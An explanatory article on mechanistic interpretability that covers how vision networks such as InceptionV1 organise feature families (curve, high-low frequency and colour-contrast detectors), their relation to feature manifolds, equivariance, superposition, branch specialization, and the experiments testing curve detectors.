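# How neural networks arrange families of related features

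## What a feature family is and what it means for one to lie on a manifold

A *feature family* is a group of features in one layer of a neural network that respond to different versions of the same thing. The standard example is a set of curve detectors in an image classifier that differ only in the orientation of curve they respond to most strongly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what trained networks compute by studying their internal parts, have described many such families since 2020. More recent work describes similar arrangements geometrically. As a curve turns or a colour changes hue, the network's internal state moves along a bent path, and each member of the family responds on one stretch of that path. Both descriptions often fit the same network, but the first is about a group of features and the second is about the path of the internal state, so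 evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

### Units, activation vectors and directions

A convolutional network processes an image in layers, each made up of channels. Each channel applies the same small set of learned weights at every position of the image, which gives one number per position. A channel is also called a *unit* or neuron. In most of these networks, each number then passes through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

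The *activation vector* at a position is the list of all the units' outputs there. InceptionV1 is a 2014 image classifier in which researchers first described most of the known families. Its layer 3b has 480 units, so each position in that layer gives 480 numbers, or one point in a 480-dimensional activation space. A language model has an activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of each image position.

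A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. In the simplest case, a single unit responds to one recognisable thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed more generally that features correspond to directions in activation space, where a direction is any weighted combination of units. The paper presented this claim as speculative and reported an awkward case, an InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

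Their explanation was *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting features share units. In one middle layer of InceptionV1 they found a clean car detector, built from wheels below and windows above. In the next layer the car feature was spread over several units that mostly responded to dogs. This sharing causes little interference if cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. Geometry also allows it, because an n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

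In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect by training tiny networks to pack five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were usually zero, the networks stored extra ones at oblique angles, which caused interference, meaning that activity in one feature looked like faint activity in others. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this applies to real networks.

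If features share units, reading units one by one will miss some of them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is the usual remedy. It is a second, smaller model that learns a large dictionary of directions, called *atoms*, and rebuilds each activation vector x from a few of them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

Here the d's are the atoms and the z's are non-negative coefficients. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that pushes most of the z's to zero on any given input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The format assumes that each atom is one direction, with one number for how strongly it is present. An orientation that can take any value from 0 to 360 degrees does not obviously fit that format.

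### Families, tuning curves and equivariance

The glossary in *Zoom In* defines a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. Interpretability researchers show which variation each member responds to most strongly with a *tuning curve*, a tool borrowed from neuroscience that plots a unit's response as one property of the stimulus changes. The classic example, recounted in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021), is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats, where many neurons respond to an edge according to its orientation, with a bell-shaped curve around a preferred angle.

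A detector with a bell-shaped response curve that peaks at 90 degrees responds equally to 80 and 100 degrees, so its output alone cannot distinguish them. Adding a second detector that peaks at 126 degrees distinguishes them, because it responds more to 100 than to 80. The members of a family can therefore determine the angle together even when no single member does.

Families also have a symmetry. Let f be the map from an input x to the outputs of a family, and let g be a transformation such as a rotation. The family is *equivariant* if

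f(g·x) = g·f(x)

On the left side of the definition, g rotates the image, while on the right it acts on the list of outputs in a way the definition leaves open. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe this action for ten curve detectors at ten orientations in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. Rotating the image by a tenth of a turn about the position in question moves each detector's output to the next detector, and the tenth's to the first, so g acts on the family by permuting its members.

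*Invariance* is the special case in which the output does not change, so f(g·x) = f(x). A dog-head unit that responds whichever way the head faces is invariant to that change in pose. Families make invariance easy to build, because the sum of all ten curve detectors' outputs stays the same when the outputs are reordered.

Trained networks satisfy the equation only approximately. The same article describes some families with missing members and others whose members differ in ways that no simple operation on the image reproduces, such as whether a dog head has a long or short snout. A small example shows how a network can also be equivariant with no transformed copies in it.

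### One angle, two codes

A *manifold*, loosely, is a continuous set of points that may be curved. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, separate two ways of counting its dimensions. The *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to locate a point on the manifold. The *embedding dimension* is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space that the manifold extends into. A ring has intrinsic dimension one, and its embedding dimension is two if it is flat but can be much higher if it is warped. Their example from biology is the head-direction system of mice. An earlier study found that neural activity in this system lay on a ring, bent like a twisted elastic band, and that position on the ring matched the direction the animal faced.

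If a network stores an angle θ in two units as (cos θ, sin θ), the activation vector goes once around a circle as θ completes one full turn. Kriegeskorte and Wei use the same pair of tuning curves and add that the circle flattens into an ellipse if the curves are not exactly a quarter-cycle apart.

Now store the same angle in ten units whose preferred angles θ_k lie 36 degrees apart. Give each a tent-shaped bump for a tuning curve, with height 1 at the preferred angle and a straight fall to 0 at 36 degrees on either side:

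r_k(θ) = max(0, 1 − |θ − θ_k| / 36°)

where the difference between the angles runs the short way round. At θ = 36° one unit outputs 1 and the rest output 0. At 45° that unit outputs 0.75, its neighbour at 72° outputs 0.25, and the other eight are silent. As θ increases, the activation vector travels in a straight line from a point on one axis to a point on the next, and after ten such lines it is back where it began. This too is a closed loop of intrinsic dimension one. But its ten corners lie on ten different axes, and no flat subspace of fewer than nine dimensions contains them all.

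Only the ten-unit code contains a family. Turning the stimulus by 36 degrees moves each of its ten outputs one place along the list. In the two-unit code, turning the stimulus by 90 degrees changes (cos θ, sin θ) to (−sin θ, cos θ), which takes a change of sign as well as a swap. The two units could be called a family of two, since sine is cosine shifted by a quarter-turn, but that family would lack units that peak at 180 and 270 degrees. The two-unit code is still equivariant, and more exactly so than the ten-unit code. Turning the stimulus by any angle α multiplies the two-unit activation vector by the rotation matrix for α, whereas the ten-unit code has a matching permutation only for multiples of 36 degrees.

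The width of the bumps strongly affects the shape of the loop. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that narrow tuning curves give a sharply bent loop that needs many dimensions, while wide ones give a nearly circular loop with most of the variance in two. We can illustrate this by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the tents, assuming that all angles are equally common. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most.

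| Code for the angle | Share of variance in the first two components | Components needed for 80% of variance | Contains a family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos θ and sin θ | 100% | 2 | no |
| Ten tents, reaching 36° either side | 33% | 6 | yes |
| Ten tents, reaching 108° either side | 89% | 2 | yes |
| Ten narrow tents after a random rotation of activation space | 33% | 6 | no |

Strictly speaking, the loop from the wide tents also extends into nine dimensions. It counts as two-dimensional only under a variance threshold. Jazayeri and Ostojic report that 80% is a common choice but studies differ, so an embedding dimension quoted without its threshold is hard to interpret. When data are noisy, most estimation methods also tend to overstate both kinds of dimension.

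The last row of the table rests on a general argument from Kriegeskorte and Wei. Rotating the whole set of activation vectors preserves every distance between them, so their geometry stays the same. But it turns each unit's tuning curve into a mixture of the old ones, and after a random rotation the ten bumps are gone. A manifold therefore does not imply a family, because a family depends on which directions the detectors (units or SAE atoms) lie along, while a manifold is a property of the set of activation vectors, whichever axes describe it.

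Conversely, a feature family does not always give a manifold. If every tuning curve is continuous, sweeping the stimulus through its range traces a continuous path, which Kriegeskorte and Wei treat as a manifold as long as it does not cross itself. But it can cross itself. For example, if we delete the units for 108 and 252 degrees from the narrow tents, every remaining unit outputs zero at both angles, so the loop passes through the origin twice and two different orientations give the same activation vector. Other families have no continuum because their members are related by a discrete transformation, such as reflection. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* describes many pairs of units that are mirror images of each other, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right.

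So a ring in a PCA plot does not show that there are ten detectors, and even if there are ten, we cannot tell from that alone how many dimensions their ring occupies.

### Other things that go by similar names

A *feature manifold* is the curved, low-dimensional set of points that activations trace as one concept varies. The *data manifold* is the set of realistic inputs within the space of all possible inputs. When a photograph is rotated through a full turn, its pixel values trace a loop in input space. Even a network with random weights maps this loop to a closed path in activation space, because the network is a continuous function. A loop in the activations is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network has learned anything about rotation. Stronger evidence would be a low embedding dimension that results from training, or signs that later layers use the position on the loop.

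The interpretability company Goodfire argues that feature manifolds inherit their shape from the world by way of the data. For example, Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* explains that neighbouring months occur in similar contexts in text, and a language model fitted to that text arranges the months in a cycle. The same article describes a model that Goodfire trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls about in a valley. Images of the car at successive positions gave activations along a curve. To test whether the model used this curve, Goodfire moved an activation along it, and the car in the predicted frame moved smoothly over the hill. Moving the activation in a straight line between two points on the curve instead gave garbled frames, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place. This is one small model of one simulated system, but the intervention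 shows that the model's output depended on the curve.

The term *object manifold* comes from computational neuroscience, where it means the set of all responses to a single object or category across every pose, size and lighting condition. Researchers usually ask how easily a flat boundary can separate one object's manifold from another's. A feature manifold represents how one property varies across inputs that may show quite different objects. For example, a ring that represents the orientation of curves includes responses to both the rims of cups and the backs of cats.

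*Topographic maps* in the cortex are physical arrangements of neurons. In many mammals, for example, neurons that prefer similar orientations lie near each other in the tissue. The channels of a convolutional layer have no such arrangement. Their numbering is arbitrary, because shuffling the channels along with the weights that connect them does not change what the network computes. When a diagram shows ten curve detectors in a circle, a researcher has ordered them by their tuning curves.

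### One-dimensional and multidimensional features

If a feature is a direction, it is hard to say what a ring is. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Zoom In* and *Toy Models of Superposition*, discussed this in the July 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes from the AI company Anthropic. He was responding to a paper by Engels and colleagues, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Olah conceded that the 2022 definition of a linear representation had treated two claims as one. The first is that each feature is a one-dimensional object, a single direction with a strength. The second is that features are mathematically linear, which has two parts. Under *composition as addition*, when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their contributions. Under *intensity as scaling*, a stronger instance of a feature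 is the same vector multiplied by a larger number.

Olah regarded the second claim as the deeper of the two. Most existing methods need little change if some features turn out to be multidimensional, but if features do not add and scale, basic questions such as how to interpret weights are open again.

A ring can satisfy both parts of the second claim. Fix the angle and vary only the strength, and the activation moves along a *ray* from the origin. Do this for every angle and the rays together form a cone, down which the whole ring shrinks to a point as the feature fades. Each ray has a fixed meaning and behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. This is why older evidence survives the change of definition: an experiment that reads out or adds a single direction for "Tuesday" is using one ray of whatever structure holds the days of the week. What sets the ring apart is that no ray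 has a better claim than its neighbours to be the real feature, and there are infinitely many of them. (Counting conventions differ here. Strength adds a dimension to any feature, and writers who call a ring one-dimensional are leaving it out.)

The tents meet the scaling condition only roughly. The activation vector has length 1 at a preferred angle, but halfway between two preferred angles it is (0.5, 0.5), which has length about 0.71. If length stands for strength, a curve oriented between two preferred angles is represented as weaker than an equally clear curve at a preferred angle.

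Ten one-dimensional features that often occur together could give the same picture as one continuous feature, so Olah proposed a test of continuity. If a language model represents "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single continuous feature for the days of the week over seven separate ones. He left open whether some manifolds also have a privileged set of directions, meaning a set of one-dimensional features that is particularly natural for describing them. A family of units looks like a candidate for such a set. Both descriptions fit at least one language model representation studied later. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as ten discrete features and also as a curve of intrinsic dimension one in a six-dimensional subspace.

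The note also warns that plots of the first few principal components can mislead. Neighbouring points on a feature manifold are nearly parallel as vectors, which makes them hard to tell apart, so a network may bend the manifold through more dimensions than its basic shape requires. If it does, the plot can show a clean circle, but the variance an analyst discards as noise may be what keeps neighbouring values distinct. The narrow tents are an example, with two-thirds of their variance outside the first two components. Olah added that he was not at all confident that any of these definitions would last.

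### How much the word "manifold" claims

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, turn this picture into a formal model. An activation vector is a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds out of a large collection:

x = m₁ + m₂ + …

Each manifold has d intrinsic coordinates and lies in a flat k-dimensional subspace. The two-unit circle has d = 1 and k = 2, and the loop of narrow tents has d = 1 and k = 9. When a manifold is a single ray, the model reduces to the older view of features as directions. Superposition occurs when the k values of all the manifolds add up to more than the number of available dimensions. An SAE's atoms may each cover one stretch of a manifold (*tiling*), or a small fixed group of atoms may span the whole manifold (*subspace capture*).

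Bhalla and colleagues adopt the strict definition of a manifold from differential geometry as a working assumption, and call it an open problem whether real representations meet it. In a footnote they write that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". Empirically, they use it to mean curved, low-dimensional structures that representations appear to lie on.

There are reasons to doubt that feature families lie on manifolds in the strict sense. The strict definition requires smoothness, and even the loop of tents has ten corners where it isn't smooth. ReLU networks produce such corners wherever a unit switches on or off. Experiments also sample a finite number of inputs, often with only a few values of the concept, so a smooth curve drawn through seven points for the days of the week partly reflects the analyst's choices. Goodfire, which employs several of the footnote's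 authors, published an article that calls the evidence for curved geometry inside networks "abundant and undeniable". That is defensible if it means that activations for many concepts fall along curved, low-dimensional shapes, but that wouldn't show whether the shapes are manifolds in the strict sense, and most experiments on feature families don't need them to be.

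## Families found by inspecting neurons in vision networks

Most of the known families in vision networks come from a 2020 study by the Circuits researchers, a group around Chris Olah at OpenAI. They examined all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 (three early convolutional layers, then 3a and 3b) and grouped them by what they seemed to detect.

### Sorting units by eye

The researchers drew on three main kinds of evidence. *Feature visualization* starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make a unit respond as strongly as possible, so the resulting image shows something that causes the unit to respond. *Dataset examples* are the training images that activate the unit most. They show what it responds to in practice, and can reveal a second trigger missing from the optimized image. The third kind is the weights, which connect the unit to its inputs in the previous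 layer and to the units that use its output in the next.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article from the same project, shows how these work together. For one unit in 3a, the optimised images had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. The strongest dataset examples included a microphone's latticework and a hummingbird's head feathers, both in focus against a blurred background. The unit also responded to the text of a watermark and to brushed metal next to a shiny screen, which suggests that it doesn't just detect the edges of objects. All these examples contained a change from high to low spatial frequency, meaning from dense, fine patterns to broad, smooth ones.

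Automatic labels were less reliable. Net Dissect, which matches units to concepts people have annotated in images, linked one unit in 3b most closely to cats, but the researchers thought the unit detected whiskers pointing left.

The first layer has the fewest kinds of unit. Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors make up 85% of it, according to *Distill*, a summary of the work in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. A Gabor filter responds to a small patch of light and dark stripes at one orientation, and a colour-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and roughly the opposite hue on the other. Gabor filters mostly come in pairs with opposite signs, because a single filter detects edges only at some offsets and its negative covers the gaps. In the second layer, complex Gabor detectors combine several of these filters, so their response to an edge depends little on its exact position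 or on which side is darker. Line detectors first appear in the third layer, where they make up about a quarter of the units. That layer also has tiny curve detectors, corner detectors and a single very small circle detector.

Layer 3a has 256 units, and 15 of them, about 6%, are high-low frequency detectors like the one above. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that another nine distinguish black-and-white regions from coloured ones. It also reports that 30 of the 480 units in layer 3b are curve-related, including the ten curve detectors and detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes. Layer 3b also contains some crude head detectors, and boundary detectors that combine edges, colour contrast and changes of frequency to find where one object ends and another begins.

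### The kinds of variation

Olah and colleagues listed the ways in which members of a family differ. Most of the examples below come from InceptionV1.

| What varies | Example | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, repeating after 360° | Curve detectors | Early layers |
| Rotation, repeating after 180° | Line detectors | Early layers |
| Rotation, repeating after 90° | Hatch-texture detectors | Early layers |
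| Hue | Centre-surround detectors, with one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Hue and rotation together | Colour-contrast detectors | Early layers |
| Scale | Circle detectors | Small in early layers, large in later ones |
| Left-right reflection | A person beside an animal, in either order | Middle layers |
| Looser changes | Dog heads with long or short snouts; camera perspective, in a network trained on photographs of places | No single layer |

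The three kinds of rotation differ because the patterns have different symmetries. A curve looks the same again only after a full turn, a line after half a turn, and a hatch of crossed lines after a quarter turn. The possible orientations form a circle in each case, but the circles have different lengths. Ten evenly spaced detectors are therefore 36 degrees apart for curves but would be 18 degrees apart for lines.

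Scale fits the definition of a family less well, because a family belongs to one layer and detectors for circles of different sizes are usually in different layers. Detectors spread across layers also can't trace out a feature manifold in any one layer's activation space. Even if all the circle detectors were in one layer, we would expect their preferred sizes to form a line segment instead of a loop, because scale has a smallest and a largest value.

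Snout length varies continuously in real dogs, but the example has only two versions of the head detector, one for long-snouted dogs and one for short-snouted dogs. Olah and colleagues accept that the looser changes are not equivariance in the classical sense, though they regard them as essentially the same phenomenon.

### Why colour-contrast detectors form a torus

Colour-contrast detectors vary in both hue and orientation, and the two interact. We can label an idealised detector with two angles, (h, θ). The detector prefers the hue at angle h on the colour wheel on one side, which lies in direction θ, and the hue at h + 180° on the other side. If red is at 0° on the wheel and θ = 0° points to the right, a detector for red on the right and cyan on the left has the label (0°, 0°).

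But we could have started from the cyan side. Cyan is at 180° on the wheel and lies to the left, so the same detector also has the label (180°, 180°). Every detector has two labels in this way:

(h, θ) = (h + 180°, θ + 180°)

Olah and colleagues write the rule as (h + 180°, θ) = (h, θ + 180°), which is equivalent because adding 360° to an angle doesn't change it. In their form, swapping the two hues has the same effect as rotating the detector by 180°.

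Two independent angles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Here we have to glue the points of that torus together in pairs, which doesn't always produce another torus. For example, if (h, θ) were the same as (h + 180°, −θ), we would get a Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side.

To check the actual case, replace h and θ with their sum and difference, both taken modulo 360°:

u = θ + h
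v = θ − h

Adding 180° to both h and θ adds 360° to u and nothing to v, so the two labels of a detector give the same u and v. Conversely, suppose two labels give the same u and v, and let Δh and Δθ be the differences between them. Then Δθ + Δh and Δθ − Δh are both multiples of 360°, so their sum, 2Δθ, is too. Δθ is therefore 0° or 180°, and Δh equals Δθ. So two different labels give the same u and v only if they belong to the same detector.

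Every combination of u and v also occurs, because we can take θ = (u + v)/2 and h = (u − v)/2. So each idealised detector corresponds to exactly one pair of independent angles (u, v). Two detectors are close to each other exactly when their values of u and v are close, so the family's labels form a torus.

We can also see this from the chart that Olah and colleagues drew. It covers all 360 degrees of orientation but only 180 degrees of hue, and its top edge joins its bottom edge after a 180-degree shift in orientation. Rolling up the chart along the orientation axis gives a tube, and the shift means that we turn one end halfway round before joining it to the other. We can spread that turn evenly along the tube, so the surface is still a torus. To make a Klein bottle, we would have to reflect one end instead.

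A complete set therefore needs fewer units than it first appears to. Eight evenly spaced hues and eight evenly spaced orientations give 64 labels but only 32 different detectors.

The argument holds only if the two hues are exact opposites, and in InceptionV1 they are only nearly opposite. It also fails for detectors that compare a colour with the absence of colour, which become common from 3a onwards. Changing the hue of such a detector by 180 degrees leaves the colour on the same side, so no two labels describe the same detector. A full family of these detectors would form the ordinary torus of hue and orientation, with no gluing.

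This torus is a space of labels, not a feature manifold. The detectors respond to images of edges between opposite hues. These images have the same double labels, so they also form a torus, but a chart of units cannot show whether the activations form one.

### How far to trust the groups

The Circuits researchers called their families ad hoc. They suspected that some were "real" but described many others as categories of convenience, and they left open whether the taxonomy reflects natural clusters or is just useful to people. They wrote whole articles about a few families but spent only a few minutes on many units. Layer 3b was particularly hard to categorize because many of its units seem to be early steps toward detecting parts of animals but still respond to much else.

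Some support comes from a method that doesn't start from hand-sorted groups. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) applied unsupervised dimensionality reduction to a set of activations and then visualised points along each main direction. The method recovered the known variations in an artificial bank of Gabor filters and the variations its authors had hypothesised for the first two layers of InceptionV1. This is reassuring about the simplest layers, but the hypotheses were the authors' own, and the harder groups in 3a and 3b come later in the network.

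Inspecting neurons can also miss members of a family. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that do not appear among the neurons of the well-studied family. The network may therefore represent a feature even if no neuron in the family detects it.

The strongest examples come mostly from early layers. Rotated copies become less prominent towards the middle of the network, where mirrored pairs are more common, so the ring of curve detectors is a poor guide to how later features are arranged. Some colour units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, but Olah and colleagues chose cleaner ones for their diagrams of hue equivariance.

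### The same families in other networks

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues showed that two families, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, appear in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as well as InceptionV1, although these image classifiers have quite different designs. They also saw a few low-level features form repeatedly in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch and in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. They called this evidence anecdotal because they hadn't compared networks systematically.

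*High-Low Frequency Detectors* identifies individual high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, 29% to 33% of the way through each network. The family's preferred orientations vary between networks but cover the full 360 degrees in each. InceptionV4 is a less independent case because it descends from InceptionV1. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, the article reports only candidate detectors, for three orientations.

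Entezari and Bair (2019) had already found something similar in AlexNet while following up on neurons in the macaque visual cortex that respond selectively to blur. They showed AlexNet the same kind of simple shapes that researchers had shown to the monkeys, and found many blur-selective units, including a prominent set that responded to boundaries between blurred and sharp regions. Blurring removes high frequencies, so these units are at least closely related to the high-low frequency detectors. This is useful evidence because Entezari and Bair used different methods and began from a question about monkeys, so they weren't looking for the Circuits team's categories.

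In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues mentioned that some neuroscientists thought high-low frequency detectors might be a feature that artificial networks could predict before anyone found it in brains. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* describes a similar feature in mice. Researchers built neural-network models of individual mouse neurons and used them to predict which images would excite the cells. The cells had receptive fields in two parts, one tuned to high and the other to low spatial frequencies. However, AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) adds that one part responds to texture while the other needs a precisely arranged pattern. High-low frequency detectors have no such requirement, so the match is incomplete. Even a complete match between single cells would not establish a family, because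 we would also need to know whether the cells come in a range of orientations.

Vision transformers are a harder test, because they divide an image into patches and process these as tokens instead of sliding filters across it. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract about 6,600 features from all layers of such models. They found that the features progress from low-level patterns to high-level meaning, and that some are specialised for curves. Curve features therefore also occur outside convolutional networks, although these are dictionary features, while the families in InceptionV1 are made of single units.

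### Families and branches

From layer 3a onwards, each layer of InceptionV1 has four parallel *branches*, sets of units that cannot use each other's intermediate results. Voss and colleagues found that some hand-sorted groups sit entirely within one branch. All nine of the detectors in 3a that separate black-and-white from colour are in the branch with 5×5 filters, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 units. In 3b, all 30 curve-related units are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 units. Voss and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10⁸ for the 3a group and less than 1 in 10²⁰ for the 3b group.

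The categories drawn by eye line up with a division in the network's wiring, which is evidence that they are more than a human convenience. This evidence supports the broad category of curve-related units better than the finer families within it, since curves, circles and spirals all share the branch. Filter size might also explain part of the effect, because large filters could suit curves. Voss and colleagues argue that filter size alone would not explain why the 5×5 branch contains no curve detectors in 3a and no colour detectors in 3b, since the two layers are adjacent and have fairly similar features.

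AlexNet's designers divided its first two layers into two branches to train it on two processors. One branch developed black-and-white Gabor filters, while the other developed low-frequency colour detectors. Voss and colleagues found the same division whenever they retrained AlexNet, and in other networks with similar branches. They also examined the weights between the first two convolutional layers of a version of InceptionV1, which have no branches. The main pattern in those weights separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the second seemed to separate units by frequency. This suggests that branches make an existing division easier to see. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) extends the finding to generative networks, whose branches separated elements of an image such as lighting and fur texture.

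The evidence is less clear for InceptionV1's middle layers, 4a to 4e. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on each whole layer and measured how much of each feature came from each branch. In 4b and 4c, features for animals facing left or right were concentrated in the 5×5 branch, which fits the mirrored pairs that Olah and colleagues saw at this depth. In 4d, features for animal parts drew only about 40% to 60% of their strength from that branch, which is a large share for a small branch but far from the complete separation in 3b. Bozoukov also gives examples rather than a full taxonomy.

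Bozoukov also plotted dictionary directions from 4b and 4c with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional points into two dimensions, and saw the animal features form a ring around the others. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than overall shape, so the flattening could have created the ring.

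## Curve detectors tested with controlled images

Olah and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, listed the curve detectors as a family but left open whether they really detect curves. Nick Cammarata and other members of the Circuits group investigated that question the same year. They expected to understand the ten curve detectors in layer 3b within a week but spent months on them.

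Curve detectors made a good test case because their existence is disputed but not too hard to study. Researchers broadly accept that early units detect edges, while many doubt that later ones detect ears or faces. Curves are practical to test because an experimenter can draw one with an exact orientation and radius, and layer 3b, where the detectors are found, is only a few steps from the image. InceptionV1 developed these detectors even though it was trained only to sort photographs into categories.

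Cammarata and his co-workers made four claims about the ten units:

- *Causality*: the units respond to curves, not to something else that often accompanies curves.
- *Generality*: they respond to many kinds of curve, across a wide range of radii and regardless of colour, brightness or texture.
- *Purity*: they have no meaningful second function.
- *Family*: together they cover all orientations.

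### Do curves cause the response?

Feature visualization of the ten units always produced images of curves, even when the researchers also optimized the images for variety, which would tend to reveal anything else that activates a unit. Olah and colleagues regard this as causal evidence because the procedure adds something to the image only if it increases the unit's output.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose feature visualizations, which are images optimised to activate a unit, showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handle natural images. They also found that ordinary networks process optimised images very differently from natural ones. So an optimised image of a curve shows that a curve can activate a unit, but not that curves are what activate it in photographs.

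Photographs can also leave it unclear what a unit detects. Many of the images that most strongly activated one curve detector were of clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. A unit gives only one number for the patch of image it covers, which doesn't show which part of the patch mattered.

The researchers addressed this with *attribution*, which divides a unit's response among its inputs. They multiplied each 3a unit's output at each position by the weight connecting it to the curve detector. They then used feature visualization to draw the combination of 3a features that had contributed most, whether by exciting or inhibiting the detector. The drawings showed that the detector was responding to the curves in the photographs.

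Attribution treats the curve detector's input as a weighted sum of the outputs of 3a. Olah and colleagues note that their weights for these units combine two successive steps and ignore the ReLU between them, so the contributions are approximate. Still, attribution works on ordinary photographs, so it is a useful check on the optimised images.

### One unit across the dataset

Some of the experiments took a lot of manual work, so the researchers did them on a single unit, 3b:379 (number 379 in layer 3b). Its average value before the ReLU is about −200 across the dataset. It fires (has a positive value) in only about 11% of cases, and stronger responses are exponentially rarer.

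The researchers then sampled photographs at random from different parts of this range:

| Value of 3b:379 before the ReLU | What the photographs tended to contain |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the unit's optimised image |
| Weakly positive | Curves that were too flat, slightly off in orientation or flawed in some other way |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arcs, and some curves about 45° off |
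| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° off |

A curve at the wrong orientation suppresses a curve detector more than no curve does. This difference doesn't reach later layers, because the ReLU outputs zero in both cases.

To quantify the pattern, Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. He labelled an image *curve* if it had a curve at about the unit's preferred orientation across most of its width, and *imperfect curve* if the curve had a clear defect, such as an angle that interrupted it. He used *opposing curve* if the curve was more than 45° from the preferred orientation, and *unrelated* if the image had no curve. Activation separated the labels cleanly, and images labelled *curve* had the highest activations.

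However, many photographs that activated the unit had neither of the two favourable labels. Attribution showed subtle curves in many of them, and the researchers suggested that the unit is better than a person at noticing such curves. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, which made faint ones hard to judge. The suggestion is plausible, but attribution is not a fully independent check on the labels. Attribution drawings combine features from 3a, some of which are early curve detectors, so they could show a curve where a person would reasonably see none.

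The sampling also makes the results look better. Cammarata labelled the same number of photographs from each range of activation, although strong activations are many orders of magnitude rarer than weak ones. When the researchers weighted the results by how often each activation occurs, the strong responses were too rare to see on the graph. Most of the images that counted as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

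They argued that frequency is the wrong measure, because a unit affects later layers more when its output is large. They instead weighted each activation value a by its contribution to the average output:

contribution of a = a × (probability of a)

For example, an output of 1,000 that occurs once in 10,000 positions adds 0.1 to the average, as does an output of 100 that occurs once in 1,000 positions. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

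The researchers considered the 55% figure conservative, and thought labelling errors and noisy images could explain the rest. Some later steps favour strong activations even more than this measure does, such as max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a neighbourhood. But almost half of the unit's average output came from photographs in which the labeller saw no suitable curve. This result is weak support for purity, and it comes from one person's labels for one of the ten units. The evidence that strong activations indicate curves is much better.

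### Rotating the photographs

Ten units that respond to curves at different orientations may be versions of the same detector, or they may depend on different objects, such as clock rims or the backs of animals. To test this, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one curve detector and recorded how the whole family responded. As a photograph turned, the first unit's response gradually faded and the unit for the next orientation began to fire. Each unit had a roughly bell-shaped tuning curve around its preferred orientation.

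Since the content of each photograph stayed the same, the units must respond to much the same thing at different angles. The experiment is also a fairly direct test of the equivariance described earlier, and it supports an approximate version. Exact equivariance would require evenly spaced units with tuning curves of the same shape and height, but one unit can take over from the next without meeting either condition.

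The test draws partly on neuroscience. Olah and colleagues thank Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves and about the importance of families. They say this made their work much stronger.

### Drawing the curves

Photographs contain almost every kind of curve, but the radius and orientation of those curves aren't labelled. The researchers therefore drew artificial curves, as neuroscientists had done when looking for curve-detecting cells in animals. They varied radius and orientation independently and plotted each unit's response as a heatmap. Some drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Each unit responded most strongly to drawings whose orientation and curvature resembled those of its optimised image.

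The active region of each heatmap was roughly triangular. A unit responded to a narrow range of orientations when the curve was nearly straight and to a wider range when it bent tightly. This is because a tighter curve contains more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them. An arc 60 pixels long turns through about 57° if its radius is 60 pixels, but about 29° if its radius is 120 pixels.

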